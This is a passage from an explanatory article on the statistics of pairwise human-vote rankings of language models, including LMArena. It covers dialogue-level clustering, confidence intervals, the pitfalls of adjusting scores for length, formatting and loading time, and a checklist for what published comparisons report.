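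Websites often can't identify people reliably. Zilinskas and colleagues had no user identifiers in their data, so they kept one vote per conversation and, as a partial check, resampled whole weeks. Chen and colleagues had visitor identifiers, but a single identifier covered more than 50,000 conversations from visitors without a stored cookie, so they treated each session in that group as a separate visitor. In their study of congestion, they also allowed for correlation between conversations on the same day, because a busy server affects everyone.

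LMArena's 2025 release includes an identifier for each continuous dialogue, so outside researchers can resample whole dialogues. The company's ranking software, Arena-Rank, now calculates confidence intervals with a formula, which is much faster than resampling. LMArena's basic example for the software reads only the names of the two models and the winner. Intervals calculated from those fields alone can't account for votes that share a dialogue.

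Grouping doesn't always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) allowed for correlation between judgements of the same prompt and found almost no change in the uncertainty, though this may not hold for judgements grouped by person or dialogue. Grouping mattered a great deal in simulations for *OSCAR*, where five AI judges assessed the same answers to each prompt. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 83% to 84% of the time when the calculation ignored the shared prompts, and about 95% when it accounted for them.

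Wider intervals don't correct a bias that the model leaves out. When the simulated ranking omitted position, length and company loyalty, its intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgements, even after accounting for shared prompts. With 10,000 judgements, this fell to 36% because the intervals were narrower but still centred on the wrong value.

### When an adjustment removes too much

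A site can safely adjust for things it decides itself, such as which side of the screen each answer appears on. Adjusting for something the model caused is riskier, because it may remove part of the model's quality from the measured result.

Suppose A's answers are longer only because they explain a step that B leaves out, and raters prefer A for that reason. A's lead may disappear after adjusting for length, which estimates how A would do if both answers were equally long. But A could only match B's length by leaving out the step too. So unlike the raw score, the adjusted score describes a hypothetical pair of answers instead of the ones people would receive.

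The choice can change a ranking substantially. The French site adjusts for length and formatting by default. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared its rankings without and with the adjustment in July 2026, GPT-5.3 moved from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The outside tests of capability mentioned at the start don't support the adjusted order. It may look more plausible to people who expect GPT-5.3 to lead, but that expectation isn't evidence that the adjustment is right.

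Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. They also suggest showing the same answer with and without formatting to randomly chosen users, which would directly measure the effect of bold text and headings. Length would be harder to test this way, because shortening an answer usually changes what it says.

Adjusting for loading time raises the same problem with models that think before they answer, because the loading-time term can absorb part of the benefit of thinking. This may be one reason Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell so far in Scale AI's ranking after that adjustment.

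A narrower adjustment could use Chen and colleagues' measure of slowness, which is relative to each model's usual time. This would correct for delays caused by a busy server without penalising a model for the time it spends thinking. It would not remove any effect of a model's usual slowness on voters, so matching the display times is still better where a site can do it.

The state of the dialogue also depends partly on a model's own earlier answers. In the earlier example with separate histories, A won 61% of the final votes after three turns because it made fewer mistakes than B. If an analyst looked only at dialogues in which neither model had made a mistake in the first two turns, A would win 55%. That figure fairly measures the third answer, but it leaves out A's advantage from making fewer mistakes in the first two turns.

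This objection applies even to the term for the current model. Someone may be talking to Claude because it suits their work, so an advantage for Claude in that conversation may reflect a real preference. Removing that advantage makes sense for a ranking meant to describe a newcomer's experience, but less sense for one meant to describe how well people's chosen models serve them.

### What a published comparison should report

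- How the software chose the models and assigned their sides, and whether it drew the sides again at each vote.
- What raters could see, including names, sources and reasoning, and how the site timed the two answers.
- What each model had read before answering, who wrote it, and what happened to the history after a tie.
- The numbers of people, dialogues and votes, how many votes each dialogue supplied, and how many dialogues ended without one.
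- How the scores treat ties, "both are bad" votes and skipped comparisons.
- Scores from first votes and from later votes, and whether votes or dialogues have equal weight.
- Raw and adjusted scores side by side, with the estimated size of every adjustment, including those for position and the current model.
- Whether the confidence intervals treat votes, dialogues or people as independent.
- Where privacy allows, data with anonymous identifiers for people and dialogues, the side and timing of each answer, and the author of each earlier answer.
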